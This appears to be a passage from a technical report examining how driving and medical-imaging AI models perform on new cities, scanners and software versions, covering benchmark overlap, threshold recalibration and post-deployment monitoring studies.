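NAVSIM, the benchmark that most end-to-end models report, contains about 115,000 recorded scenes from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The model receives the sensor data for one moment of a recorded drive and plans the next four seconds. A simulator moves the car along that plan while all other road users repeat what they did in the recording. The result is a score from 0 to 100:

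score = (no at-fault collision) × (stays on the drivable area) × (weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort).

Because the terms are multiplied, a single collision or road exit can reduce the score to zero.

Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6% of the test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. They built a geographic split that assigns whole regions of each city to training, validation or testing, which lowers this share to 0.2%. All four cities and the main kinds of situation, such as roundabouts, highways and drop-off zones, appear in all three parts.

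Scores from the two splits are not directly comparable, because their test sets contain different scenes. On those scores, models with sensors lose only 0.3 to 2.1 points on the geographic split, and a model without sensors gains 2.3. Both versions of each model were therefore tested on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on. The version trained on the original split may have learned the same street from another drive, while the version trained on the geographic split has never seen it.

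| Model | Score, original split | Score, geographic split | Difference | Scenes scored zero, original | Scenes scored zero, geographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive (cameras and lidar) | 87.5 | 81.4 | −6.1 | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| LTF (cameras) | 81.0 | 77.2 | −3.8 | 12.1% | 15.1% |
| DrivoR (cameras) | 93.2 | 89.7 | −3.4 | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.3 | 62.8 | −1.5 | 28.4% | 30.1% |

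Ego-MLP receives only the car's own motion and past path as input, so it cannot recognise a street. Its loss of 1.5 points roughly indicates how much of a model's loss comes from the different selection of training scenes.

The last two columns matter most for a reliability claim, because a buyer who looked only at the average would miss the rise in complete failures. DrivoR's average fell by less than 4%, but the share of scenes on which it scored zero doubled. Scenes that did not score zero lost at most 1.4 points on average, and zero scores account for roughly three quarters of the loss in each model with sensors.

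Further checks support the explanation that the models had learned the streets. At 6,769 of the 7,941 places, an earlier training drive had passed within five metres in the same direction. DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points at these places and 0.7 at the other 1,172, while DrivoR lost 4.0 and 0.3. Poh and colleagues also trained DiffusionDrive and LTF three times on each split, and the gap appeared in all 18 pairings, so it does not depend on a single training run.

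The most direct evidence comes from the maps that DiffusionDrive and LTF draw of their surroundings. About 65% of the mapped area is out of the cameras' view or hidden behind something. Trained on the original split, DiffusionDrive drew the invisible road about as accurately as the visible road, with overlaps with the true map of 0.65 and 0.66. Trained on the geographic split, it reached 0.48 for the invisible road and 0.54 for the visible road. The model uses only the current moment's data, so it must have stored the invisible road during training. Removing the part of training that teaches the models to draw maps hardly changed DiffusionDrive's gap and increased LTF's from 3.5 to 5.8 points.

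Poh and colleagues treat the overlap as a flaw in the benchmark, and it is one for measuring generalisation. Whether it is a flaw for certification depends on where the car will drive. If a robotaxi company records every street in its service area and its cars never leave that area, they will drive only on streets the model was trained on, so the original split is closer to their operational profile than the geographic one. A manufacturer that sells cars to the public needs the results from the geographic split. DiffusionDrive fails on about 5% of NAVSIM scenes under the original split and about 11% under the geographic split.

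### The dispute over Pittsburgh

Researchers at Bosch had already tested whether driving models rely on remembered locations, and found no sign of it. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) removed all Pittsburgh scenes from DrivoR's training data and tested it only in Pittsburgh. Its score rose from 39.0 to 42.7, when it should have dropped if the model had relied on remembered streets. They also removed two towns from training in Bench2Drive, a benchmark set in simulated towns, and the score stayed about the same (61.0 before, 61.2 after). They concluded that memorised locations were unlikely to be the main reason for high scores.

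Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh experiment with other models and got the opposite result. When Pittsburgh was left out of training, DiffusionDrive's score there fell from 85.8 to 75.0 and LTF's from 79.4 to 68.8. Both models lost less than one point in the other three cities. Ego-MLP, which uses no sensor data, lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh.

The two studies tested models on different kinds of scenes. Löwens and colleagues used NAVSIM's second version, in which a model plans first from a recorded scene, as in the first version, and then from artificial images rendered for positions near the recorded path, with traffic that reacts to the car. The Pittsburgh losses of about 11 points come from recorded scenes only. A model that has memorized a street may also have memorized the line that earlier drivers took through it, and the human driver in a recorded test scene probably took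 nearly the same line. That memory could help less from a rendered position off the line. This would reconcile the two results, but neither team has tested it.

Poh and colleagues checked whether the second version's harder scenes explain the difference. On that version's recorded first stage alone, leaving out Pittsburgh lowered DiffusionDrive's score by 19.4 points and LTF's by 15.9. The harder scenes therefore made the loss larger, and the difference must come from the rendered stage, the reacting traffic or the model.

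The choice of model is a serious possible explanation, because Poh and colleagues left DrivoR out of their Pittsburgh experiment and Löwens and colleagues tested only DrivoR there. But DrivoR also lost 9.1 points under the geographic split at the Pittsburgh places that a training drive had passed, well above its average loss.

Chance may also play a part. The recorded Pittsburgh scenes in the harder set number only 174, from 19 drives, and scenes from one drive resemble each other. For DiffusionDrive, the 95% interval around the loss of 19.4 points runs from 12.0 to 28.9. Löwens and colleagues give no interval for their rise of 3.7 points, so a loss of a few points could easily have escaped them, though one of 15 probably could not. (They also report that removing Pittsburgh cost about a fifth of the training data, whereas in the repetition it cost less than a tenth. Neither paper explains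 the discrepancy.)

DrivoR still scores 89.7 on streets it has never seen, so most of its performance does not come from memory, as Löwens and colleagues claimed. Yet it fails completely on twice as many scenes there as on streets it has seen. Testing on streets from the training data therefore makes little difference when judging the model's overall performance, but it matters when stating a failure rate.

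### From Boston to Singapore

Because nuScenes covers two countries, researchers can train on one and test on the other. They report trajectory error, the average distance in metres between the planned path and the human driver's path over the next three seconds, and collision rate, the share of plans that would have hit a recorded road user.

In *RoCA*, a 2025 paper from Qualcomm, Yasarla, Han and colleagues moved two end-to-end models between cities in both directions. They also trained the models further on recorded human driving in the new city, first with ordinary fine-tuning and then with their own method.

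| Model and direction | No adaptation | Ordinary fine-tuning in the new city | RoCA with the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive, Boston to Singapore | 0.904 m, 0.174% | 0.544 m, 0.114% | 0.492 m, 0.096% |
| SparseDrive, Singapore to Boston | 1.014 m, 0.241% | 0.671 m, 0.122% | 0.511 m, 0.104% |
| VAD, Boston to Singapore | 1.245 m, 0.430% | 1.193 m, 0.263% | 0.946 m, 0.178% |
| VAD, Singapore to Boston | 1.157 m, 0.224% | 1.105 m, 0.190% | 0.890 m, 0.169% |

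RoCA builds a library of typical driving situations, each with a suitable path. For a new scene, it estimates a path from the most similar entries and computes how uncertain that estimate is. The uncertainty is large when the scene resembles nothing in the library, so engineers can use it to choose which scenes from the new city to train on. With 5% of the Singapore training data chosen this way, SparseDrive's error fell to 0.673 m, and with 15% it fell to 0.561 m. Ordinary fine-tuning on a random 5% left the error almost unchanged (0.891 m), and the collision rate rose from 0.174% to 0.198%. The benefit of a small local sample therefore depends on how engineers choose and use it.

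The table contains no model trained and tested in the same city, so it does not show how much of the error comes from changing cities. SparseDrive trained on both cities had an error of 0.65 m on the full test set, which suggests that changing cities adds roughly 0.25 to 0.35 m. *CityGen* (2026) describes a benchmark that trains models on all Singapore scenes, tests them on all Boston scenes and compares them with a reference model trained on the whole collection.

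In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained SparseDrive only on Boston and reported its Singapore results by district, before and after their method adapted the model at test time.

| Test location | Trajectory error before | Trajectory error after | Collision rate before | Collision rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
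| Boston | 0.61 m | – | 0.01% | – |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 0.10% | 0.06% |

One-North and Queenstown have nearly the same trajectory error, but the collision rate in One-North is more than four times as high. A single figure for the whole city therefore does not describe any district well.

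The Boston row probably makes the model look better than it is. If the test followed the usual division of nuScenes, most of the Boston test streets were also training streets. Poh and colleagues trained SparseDrive on both cities with a geographic split of nuScenes, so that only the test streets were new. Its collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.79%, higher than in any of the three Singapore districts, while its trajectory error rose only from 0.61 m to 0.76 m. The papers may differ in evaluation details, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that unfamiliar streets alone could explain the extra collisions in Singapore, but not the larger trajectory error there.

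The collision rates are based on very few events. The whole nuScenes validation set has 6,019 frames, so a rate of 0.01% is less than one frame, and the drop from 0.174% to 0.096% in the RoCA table is a drop from at most about ten colliding plans to six. Neighbouring frames also come from the same drive, so they are not independent. When Fang and colleagues tested a model on a small set of difficult encounters in Singapore, its collision rate was 1.15% with clear images and 0.51% with artificial fog. Fog is unlikely to make driving safer, so differences of this size can arise by chance. The trajectory error is steadier because every frame contributes to it.

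Fang and colleagues adapt the model while it runs, without labelled data. Their method adjusts fewer than 8,000 of SparseDrive's 86 million parameters to make the model more confident about what it detects and to bring its earlier plans closer to where the car then went. A human drove the car in these recordings, so the car's path continually provides information about what a good driver did. If the model were steering, the car would largely follow the plan by design, and the comparison would provide much less information. The pfd formula also assumes that the tested version and the version in use are the same, which is not true of a model that changes its parameters in service.

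A driving policy can also adapt to a new city by practising on that city's map. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes a policy that first learned from human drivers in Boston, then practised in simulation on Singapore's map, with copies of itself as the other road users. This improved its driving in Singapore much more than practising only on Boston's map, which helped a little.

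### Three reasons for a loss in a new city

A driving model can perform worse in a new city because it has not seen the streets in training, because the city as a whole is different, or because it encounters something rare that exists only there. These causes have different remedies, and most transfer experiments cannot distinguish between them.

The evidence is best for unknown streets as a cause, since the geographic split changes the streets but keeps the cities. Under this split, DiffusionDrive lost about 14 points in Pittsburgh and LTF about 7, even though other parts of the city remained in the training data. When the whole city was left out, each model lost about 11. The test scenes differed, but the two models' average losses were nearly equal, so having seen other parts of the city apparently helped little. An operator can deal with this cause in advance if assessors sort scenes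 by whether a training drive has covered the street. Much of the loss then becomes a mix shift, and the company needs the failure rate on covered and uncovered streets and the share of its trips that will use uncovered ones.

Cities differ in car sizes, lane markings, driving habits and the side of the road people drive on. Of these, researchers have isolated only the effect of car size, in the lidar detectors of 2020. Left-hand traffic may well affect every transfer from Boston to Singapore, but those transfers change everything else as well. The NAVSIM results hint that it matters. Singapore is the only one of the four cities with left-hand traffic, and it supplies 6.1% of the training scenes in the original version and 9.4% in the geographic version. At Singapore places that were new to both versions, the LTF trained with more Singapore data scored 3.7 points higher. However, this difference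 comes from about ten drives of one vehicle, and Poh and colleagues call their direct test of this explanation inconclusive. Ego-MLP's loss of 3.3 points in Pittsburgh is another small sign of city-wide differences, since that model cannot recognise streets but can learn how people in a city typically drive.

Rare local features are the hardest to measure. One of the Las Vegas scenes is a hotel driveway with a tight left curve, which hardly occurs in the training data. Both LTF and DiffusionDrive followed the curve when they had data from an earlier drive through it, and both turned too little when they did not. LTF then hit a parked car and scored zero, while DiffusionDrive cut the curve without hitting anything and kept a full score. The geographic split understates the effect of such features because its designers deliberately spread these situations over all three parts. Random sampling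 can also miss them. If a feature appears in one scene in 10,000, a random sample of 7,941 scenes has a 45% chance of not containing it. A few hundred typical scenes from the new city may be enough to correct for car size, but they will almost never include such a feature.

### Why these scores are not accident rates

A NAVSIM score is hard to interpret as a measure of safety, as the main experiment by Löwens and colleagues shows. They replaced DrivoR's camera images of the scene it had to drive through with up to ten stored views from earlier drives, all taken within 20 metres of its position. The stored views showed where the road went, but not the cars, pedestrians or traffic lights present at that moment. The model scored 91.1, against 93.7 with cameras and 94.8 for the human drivers in the recordings. With neither cameras nor stored views, it scored 72.9.

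Much of this is because the test lasts only four seconds. The model is given the car's speed and acceleration at the start. If the human driver was already braking for a red light, the model only needs to continue braking, and it can use the stored view of the junction to work out where to stop. It also drives slowly where traffic is usually dense, which avoids most trouble over so short a time.

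The blind version did much worse than the version with cameras on longer and more demanding tests. In Bench2Drive, where the car starts from a standstill and the simulator updates its view after every step, the blind version completed 21 of 220 routes without a violation, while the version with cameras completed about 67. In another simulator, where researchers added road users to recorded scenes, the blind version scored 28.1 and the version with cameras scored 53.8. On NAVSIM, the two versions are within three points of each other, even though a car that cannot see traffic would be lethal on a public road.

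Other features of the scores could make the loss look larger or smaller than it would be in real traffic. In NAVSIM's first version, other road users do not react, so they neither make way for a car that drives badly nor respond dangerously to it. The car's errors cannot build up, because the model plans only once. A small error can also lower the score as much as a large one. On a narrow street in Pittsburgh, the models trained on the geographic split planned a path a few decimetres too far to the left, which took the car outside the drivable area, and scored zero, while the models that had been trained on that street scored 98. About half of DrivoR's total loss came from road exits of less than half a metre, some of which might have no consequence in real traffic.

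The scenes do not follow an operational profile either. NAVSIM leaves out the easy ones, so the share of scenes that score zero is not a share of trips, miles or hours. The nuScenes collision rate is also hard to convert into an accident rate. nuScenes has a frame every half second, so if each colliding plan meant a crash, a collision rate of 0.1% would mean a crash about every eight minutes. In practice, a vehicle replaces its plan several times a second and may correct the mistake. It may also make errors that the recorded drive never exposed, such as drifting slowly into a position from which it cannot recover. The true accident rate could therefore be above the rate the benchmark suggests or far below it, and converting one into the other would require records of the same model in service.

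## Experiments that change one factor at a time

Experiments that change only one factor can show why a model does worse at a new site, which most external tests cannot. Zech and colleagues ran one by varying only the split of pneumonia cases between two hospitals.

If performance differs at a new site because of a mix shift, assessors can still use the old test results for certification by reweighting the failure rates, but a within-class shift requires new tests on inputs from the new site.

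### A threshold from the wrong machine

Breast screening suits such experiments because cancer registers later show which women had the disease. In the VAIB study, reported in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) ran three commercial AI systems on mammograms from three Swedish regions. The systems were Lunit INSIGHT MMG, Vara and MammoScreen, but the results list them only as AI-1, AI-2 and AI-3. The mammograms came from 7,790 examinations in the three years before a cancer diagnosis and 38,509 examinations of healthy women.

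The researchers set each system's operating threshold so that the AI detected as many cancers as the two radiologists who had originally read the images. They then deliberately applied the threshold set on images from Philips machines to images from GE machines, and vice versa.

| System | Cancers detected, Philips threshold on GE images | False positives, Philips threshold on GE images | Cancers detected, GE threshold on Philips images | False positives, GE threshold on Philips images |
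|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-1 | −30% | −78% | +33% | +442% |
| AI-2 | −13% | −39% | +11% | +63% |
| AI-3 | −33% | −70% | +33% | +436% |

These percentages are changes relative to the same system's rate on the same images with the right threshold, not percentage points. If AI-1 wrongly flags 3% of healthy women on Philips images with the right threshold (an assumed figure), a rise of 442% means that it flags about 16% with the wrong one. A fall of 30% in cancer detection means that the system misses three of every ten cancers it would otherwise have found.

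A clinic that used a GE threshold on Philips images would give its radiologists a large number of false alarms within days. If it used a Philips threshold on GE images, the radiologists would have less work, and the clinic would learn of the missed cancers only when the women developed symptoms or returned for their next screening.

Each comparison uses the same women, images and software, and changes only the threshold. The reason the two thresholds differ is less certain, because all the Philips images came from one region, Östergötland, and the GE images from the other two, so the effect of the manufacturer can't be separated from other differences between the regions. Schurz and colleagues found similar ages, breast densities and cancer frequencies in all three regions, so differences between the women are an unlikely explanation. But the AI systems also performed significantly differently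 in the two GE regions, probably because the machine models and software versions differed. "GE" is therefore too broad a demand class to have one failure rate.

Schurz and colleagues also deliberately used the wrong mix of women. Thresholds set only on women aged 40 to 49 raised false positives by 130% to 232% when applied to the whole screening population. Leaving out women with the densest breasts, about 3% of those screened, did not significantly change the AUC but raised false positives by 27% to 35%. Reweighting can correct such errors if the data contain enough women from every group.

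The study tested reweighting directly. Its full screening record for 2017 has 867 examinations with cancer and 40,022 without. A smaller sample kept all the cancers but only 4,334 of the healthy examinations, so cancer was overrepresented. When the researchers counted each healthy examination about nine times, the radiologists' accuracy figures were statistically similar to those from the full record. The method worked because they had drawn the healthy women at random from the same screening programme. Giving more weight to Philips images would not have shown how the AI performs on GE images.

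### The same slide on several scanners

Researchers can scan the same pathology slide, a thin slice of stained tissue mounted on glass, on as many scanners as they like. The tissue, patient and diagnosis stay the same, so any difference in the model's output comes from the scanning. A clinic cannot X-ray a woman on five machines for the same kind of comparison, because of the radiation.

*SCORPION* (2025), from the company Lunit, describes 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five scanners, for a total of 2,400 aligned images. Most earlier work tested models on scanners absent from training but did not check whether a model gives the same answer for the same tissue when scanned on different machines. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) similarly tests foundation models on images of the same specimens from several commercial scanners, and reports that scanner differences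 weaken the tools built on these models.

The effect of changing scanners varies by model. For *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance*, researchers took eight cases of each of 14 diagnoses (sarcomas and tumours that resemble them), stained them in one hospital and scanned them on three machines. They trained a separate classifier on the scans from each machine and tested them all on slides from one machine, an Aperio. Classifiers built on four sets of features, including those from the foundation models CONCH-v1.5 and Virchow, lost noticeable accuracy when trained on slides from another scanner, while those built on TITAN and UNI-v2 stayed accurate.

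Several tools performed almost the same on different scanners. *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* reports that a model's tumour outlines had an average overlap with the correct outlines of 82.9% to 84.6% when slides from one group of patients were scanned on five machines. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* reports AUCs of 0.870, 0.877 and 0.884 for a lung cancer tool on three scanners, though the sets of slides differed slightly because a few failed to scan on some of the machines.

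A good AUC is weak evidence that a threshold will carry over, as the missed oedema at Stanford showed. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a controlled study of identical slides in which the AUC was largely stable but calibration (how well the scores match the true probabilities) shifted with the scanner. Neither model size nor the amount of pretraining data reliably predicted robustness.

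The more informative test compares each slide's scores from the two scanners. *Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection* does this for a tool that looks for microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair, in bowel cancer. The tool's AUC was 0.88 on both scanners, and the scores had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.82 or less for older methods. Correlation alone would miss a constant shift, because adding 0.1 to every score leaves it unchanged, but the average difference between the scanners' scores was only 0.01. A buyer could reasonably use one threshold on both scanners, though a few slides near it will be classified differently.

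### A software upgrade and a change of dose

Software upgrades to mammography machines created an unplanned experiment in Grampian, in north-east Scotland. Researchers ran Mia, a commercial AI reader, on three years of images from the region's screening service. The service used five machines of the same make and model, four of which received new software at different times during those years. Mia did not change. With one threshold for all machines, its monthly recall rate was between 8% and 13% on images from the old software and between 24% and 39% on images from the new.

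The staggered dates make this almost as good as a planned experiment. A change in the women screened or in the season would have affected all the machines at once, but each machine's recall rate jumped when it was upgraded. The radiologists who read the same images were no less accurate afterwards. Researchers had not planned to test the upgrade, and noticed it only because they had plotted the recall rate by month and machine.

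Physicists can show the effect of an upgrade more directly with a phantom, a test block with breast-like structures inside. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) shows two images of one phantom, taken five months apart on the same Fujifilm machine at nearly the same exposure. A technician updated the software and image processing between the two, and the second image has visibly more contrast. This comparison isolates the update well, but nobody ran an AI on the images, and a phantom is a poor substitute for a breast.

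Researchers can also simulate a change in acquisition while keeping the patient the same. They add the noise that a lower dose would have produced to a stored image, run the model on both versions and compare the scores. They can also simulate the whole breast. Mackenzie and colleagues cite a 2023 dataset of this second kind, which covers a range of doses, and report some evidence that dose affects AI readers. Simulation allows far more variations than real machines do, and both images in each pair have exactly the same anatomy. But it can only include changes that its programmers know how to model, which excludes unexplained updates from manufacturers.

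### Resetting the threshold

The usual remedy after a change of equipment is threshold recalibration, which moves the operating threshold and leaves the model alone. It has five steps:

1. Collect images from the new machine for which the correct answers are known.
2. Run the unchanged model on them and record its scores.
3. Choose a target, such as finding eight cancers in ten.
4. Move the threshold to the score at which the model meets the target.
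5. Count both kinds of error on further images that played no part in step 4.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 women, ten of whom have cancer, and recalls every woman whose AI score is 50 or more. With its old machine, the clinic finds eight of the cancers and recalls 50 healthy women. It then replaces that machine with either X or Y. Machine X raises every score by ten points. Machine Y also raises the scores, but its images show less fine detail, and two of the cancers look like healthy tissue.

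| Machine | Threshold | Cancers found (of 10) | Healthy women recalled (of 990) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50 | 8 | 50 |
| X | 50 | 9 | 150 |
| X | 60 | 8 | 50 |
| Y | 50 | 7 | 150 |
| Y | 60 | 6 | 50 |
| Y | 45 | 8 | 250 |

For machine X, a threshold of 60 fully restores the old performance. No threshold does so for machine Y, where the clinic must either miss two more cancers or recall five times as many healthy women. Recalibration can correct any change in the scores that keeps the women in the same order, but it cannot correct a worse ranking, which lowers the AUC.

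Changing the threshold usually fixes only part of the difference between sites. In Grampian, the vendor's original threshold recalled 48% of women. New thresholds, one for each software version, reduced this to 13%, but also reduced the number of cancers found from 298 to 277 out of 303. The first human reader had found 261 and recalled 5.4% of women. In the Swedish study, all three systems ranked women better on Philips images than on GE images. A threshold chosen for GE images can therefore match the radiologists' detection rate, but with more false positives than on Philips images.

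A single threshold also fails when a clinic receives several kinds of image. Grampian needed a threshold of 0.27 for the old software and 0.43 for the new, so a value between them would have been wrong for every machine.

Finding the right answers for step 1 is slow, because cancers are rare in screening. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, estimate that keeping the margin of error on such a comparison within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers. That means more than 10,000 examinations, and each group of women needs a separate sample. In Grampian, there were so few cancer cases from after the upgrade that the vendor had to request 35 more.

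Kelly and colleagues installed Google's mammography AI at 12 sites in London, where it read images without influencing care. They had chosen its thresholds on images from about 2016. In late 2023 it recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. Its AUC was 0.98, the same as on the older images. After two weeks they raised the thresholds by a quicker method that relied mainly on the recall rate, aiming to keep the AI within two percentage points of the human reader. At the first service the AI's recall rate fell to 6.7%, against 4.7% for the reader, which just met the aim. At the second it was still 10%, against 4.7%.

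Recall rates are available within days and don't depend on knowing who has cancer, but they don't reveal the difference between machines X and Y. At a threshold of 60, the invented clinic recalls 58 women on X and 56 on Y. The repair therefore looks equally successful on both, although Y misses two more cancers. Kelly and colleagues expect that new thresholds can compensate for moderate drift, but that a substantial change in how the images are made may require retraining.

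### Paired routes in a driving simulator

Driving researchers can hold a situation fixed more strictly than hospitals can, because a simulator can replay the same street with the same traffic. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) provides 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. One route in each pair uses CARLA's standard situations, which the models were trained on. The other has the same location and traffic settings but one change, such as a deer where a pedestrian would normally cross.

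Seven learned models drove both the familiar and the altered routes. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the success rate and a driving score that drops with each violation, so it lies closer to the lower of the two. From the familiar to the altered routes, the combined score fell by an average of 16.3% in relative terms, and the success rate alone by 22.8%. SimLingo, for example, dropped from 80.9 to 62.2, a fall of 18.7 points or 23%. PlanT 2.0 had the best score on the familiar routes, but TransFuser++ overtook it on the altered ones.

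The kind of change mattered far more than the average suggests. The last column gives the average fall for the four models that drove reliably on the familiar routes.

| Change | Example | Familiar counterpart | Fall in combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a manoeuvre absent from training | Lorries block the whole road | Empty road | 53.6% |
| Unfamiliar obstacle to steer around | Car parked at an odd angle | Car parked normally | 33.6% |
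| Unfamiliar reason to brake | Animal crosses the road | Pedestrian crosses the road | 7.2% |
| Object that the car should ignore | Roadworks in the opposite lane | No roadworks | 4.4% |

The pairs match less well than the design suggests. In six of the 17 types of change, the familiar route contains no special situation. This is a fair control for three of them, because the car should drive on in both versions. The other three compare an empty road with a road that is blocked or has people walking on it, so the task becomes harder as well as less familiar. These three are among the four types that need a new manoeuvre, the group with the largest fall. Part of the 53.6% therefore comes from the extra difficulty of the task.

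Gerstenecker and colleagues partly address how hard the altered routes are by testing a driver that follows hand-written rules and receives exact data from the simulator. Its combined score fell by only 1.7%, so the routes are drivable. But the researchers had extended its rules to cover the new situations, so this result does not show how hard the routes are for a driver that meets them unprepared.

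Smaller changes to a single scene give cleaner evidence. PlanT 2.0, which also receives the exact position of every object, scored 100 at a standard roadworks site and 0 when the researchers removed the cones but left the large warning sign. TransFuser++ depended on the sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to 0 when they removed it. Both models had learned to rely on a cue that accompanies roadworks in the simulator, much like a network that detects chest tubes instead of a collapsed lung. No choice of threshold can fix this, because neither model had learned to change course when something is in the lane.

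### What single-factor experiments leave out

None of these experiments measures how often the change occurs in use, and a pfd depends on both that frequency and the failure rate. In another test, four models drove into a wall bearing a printed picture of a road. If such walls occur once in a billion trips, a model that always hits them adds one in a billion to its pfd per trip. A model that clips one in a hundred oddly parked cars, and meets such a car on every tenth trip, adds one in a thousand. The 16.3% also depends on the mix of routes the designers chose, and would have been larger with more blocked roads and fewer harmless roadworks. Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to the simulator.

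The frequencies have to come from surveys of equipment and traffic. Mackenzie and colleagues collected the settings of 498 British mammography machines of seven models, each with two to seven software versions in use. Only about a third of the 75 Siemens machines used the standard dose, and the rest ranged from 80% to 150% of it. At the hospitals covered by one physics department, up to six software versions were in use on Hologic machines at the same time, and one version stayed in use for ten years. Such a survey is a start on an operational profile for the equipment, but it counts machines rather than the women imaged on them. It also doesn't show which settings change an AI's results, which Mackenzie and colleagues plan to test next.

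Several factors can also change at once. Suppose that a new scanner raises a model's miss rate from 1% to 2%, and that dense breasts raise it by the same amount on the old scanner. These two results are consistent with a miss rate of 3%, 4% or 20% for dense breasts on the new scanner. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. If every software version in the British survey could occur with every processing setting of the same machine model, there would be 185 combinations, before counting doses, grids and compression paddles.

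Outside the laboratory, several factors usually change together. Kelly and colleagues set their thresholds on older images. By 2023, the London services had newer machines and their human readers had become more selective, and the share of women with cancer also varied during the trial. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor, which suggests that the machines were a large part of the problem. But the two models had imaged different women, so this comparison also changes more than one factor.

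## Records from systems in service

Once a hospital uses a product every day, its records contain the site's patients, scanners and rare conditions in their actual proportions. This makes them closer to an operational profile than any laboratory experiment. But the records seldom include a reliable diagnosis to check the AI against. Hospitals do not confirm every scan with a biopsy or a panel of experts, so researchers usually compare the AI with the radiologist's written report, and the radiologist may have seen the AI's result before writing it.

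### A brain-haemorrhage detector in everyday use

Software that detects bleeding inside the skull on CT scans is one of the most established AI products in radiology, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared several versions. *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues, 2025) followed one of them for a year. Its sensitivity was 93.6% at clearance and 81.5% in service, and its specificity was 92.3% at clearance and 97.4% in service. Sensitivity depended heavily on the kind of bleed.

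| Kind of bleed | Share the detector found |
|---|---|
| Acute | 86.8% |
| Subacute | 69.2% |
| Chronic | 66.8% |
| Larger than 10 mm | 95.9% |
| Small | 75.2% |
| In several compartments of the head | 93.6% |
| In one compartment | 77.8% |

In service, the detector missed 18.5% of bleeds, against 6.4% in the clearance test, and raised false alarms on 2.6% of scans without a bleed, against 7.7%. A higher operating threshold would shift both rates in these directions, as would a clinic whose bleeds are harder to see and whose other scans are easier to read than those in the clearance test.

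The change in the mix of bleed sizes can explain only part of the loss. If every bleed counts as either large or small, about 30% of those in service were large. The clearance test would have needed about 89% large bleeds to reach 93.6% with the same failure rates. Age and location probably contributed too, but the figures for each kind of bleed overlap, so their effects can't be added up from this table.

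The labels could account for more of the gap than the mix could. Three residents read 500 reports by hand, and senior radiologists settled 100 of them. The team refined its instructions for GPT-4o on 400 reports and tested them on the settled 100. GPT-4o extracted bleeds and their subtypes with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.97, and then labelled the remaining reports. After the team removed uncertain cases and postoperative bleeds, 48,208 scans remained, 3,136 of them with a bleed.

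If GPT-4o wrongly labels a scan as showing a bleed and the detector correctly doesn't flag it, the comparison counts this as a miss. If the detector found 93.6% of true bleeds, about 420 such mistakes, affecting less than 1% of the scans without a bleed, would lower its measured sensitivity to 81.5%. A test on 100 reports can't rule out an error rate that low. This is the extreme case, and I would not expect labelling mistakes alone to produce so steep a fall in sensitivity from large bleeds to small ones.

 

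The same team later extended the work to 101,944 scans of 74,142 patients from 17 hospitals. Willemink reports in *Real‑world validation still matters for imaging AI*, a post on the blog of the company Segmed, that specificity was again high (97.6%) but sensitivity for outpatients was only 72.2%. At that sensitivity, an outpatient clinic would miss about 28 bleeds in 100, rather than the 6 it would expect from the clearance figure. Willemink gives results by type of bleed and care setting, but not by hospital. All 17 hospitals belong to one health system, which may limit the variety of scanners and settings, so they provide less evidence than 17 hospitals chosen independently would.

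The best in-service evidence on scanners comes from Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025). *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* covers 332,809 head CTs from 37 US radiology practices that used a detector made by the company Aidoc. Radiologists reviewed 200 randomly chosen cases. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of a false positive were about seven times as high on Philips scanners. If one alarm in ten were false on other scanners (an assumed figure), about 44% would be false on a Philips machine.

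This looks like a within-class shift, but each practice buys its own scanners, so the Philips effect could partly come from differences between the practices. The sample of 200 cases, about five per practice, is also far too small to estimate a failure rate for any one practice, although the practices together had more than 300,000 scans.

Results vary even more across other evaluations of commercial haemorrhage tools. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* found sensitivities from 68% to 100% and lower performance in prospective studies than in retrospective ones. The range covers several products, so it overstates how much any one of them varies between hospitals.

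### Scans that never reached the model

In *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography*, O'Herlihy, Gorman and colleagues (2026) studied Aidoc's AI tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs, at the Mater Misericordiae University Hospital in Dublin. Doctors who suspect a clot order a dedicated scan, but clots also turn up by chance on scans for other purposes, such as cancer staging, and the hospital wanted the tool to check those scans too. The hospital made 5,523 such scans in the last four months of 2023, but the tool did not analyse 1,179 of them (21.3%) because it never received them.

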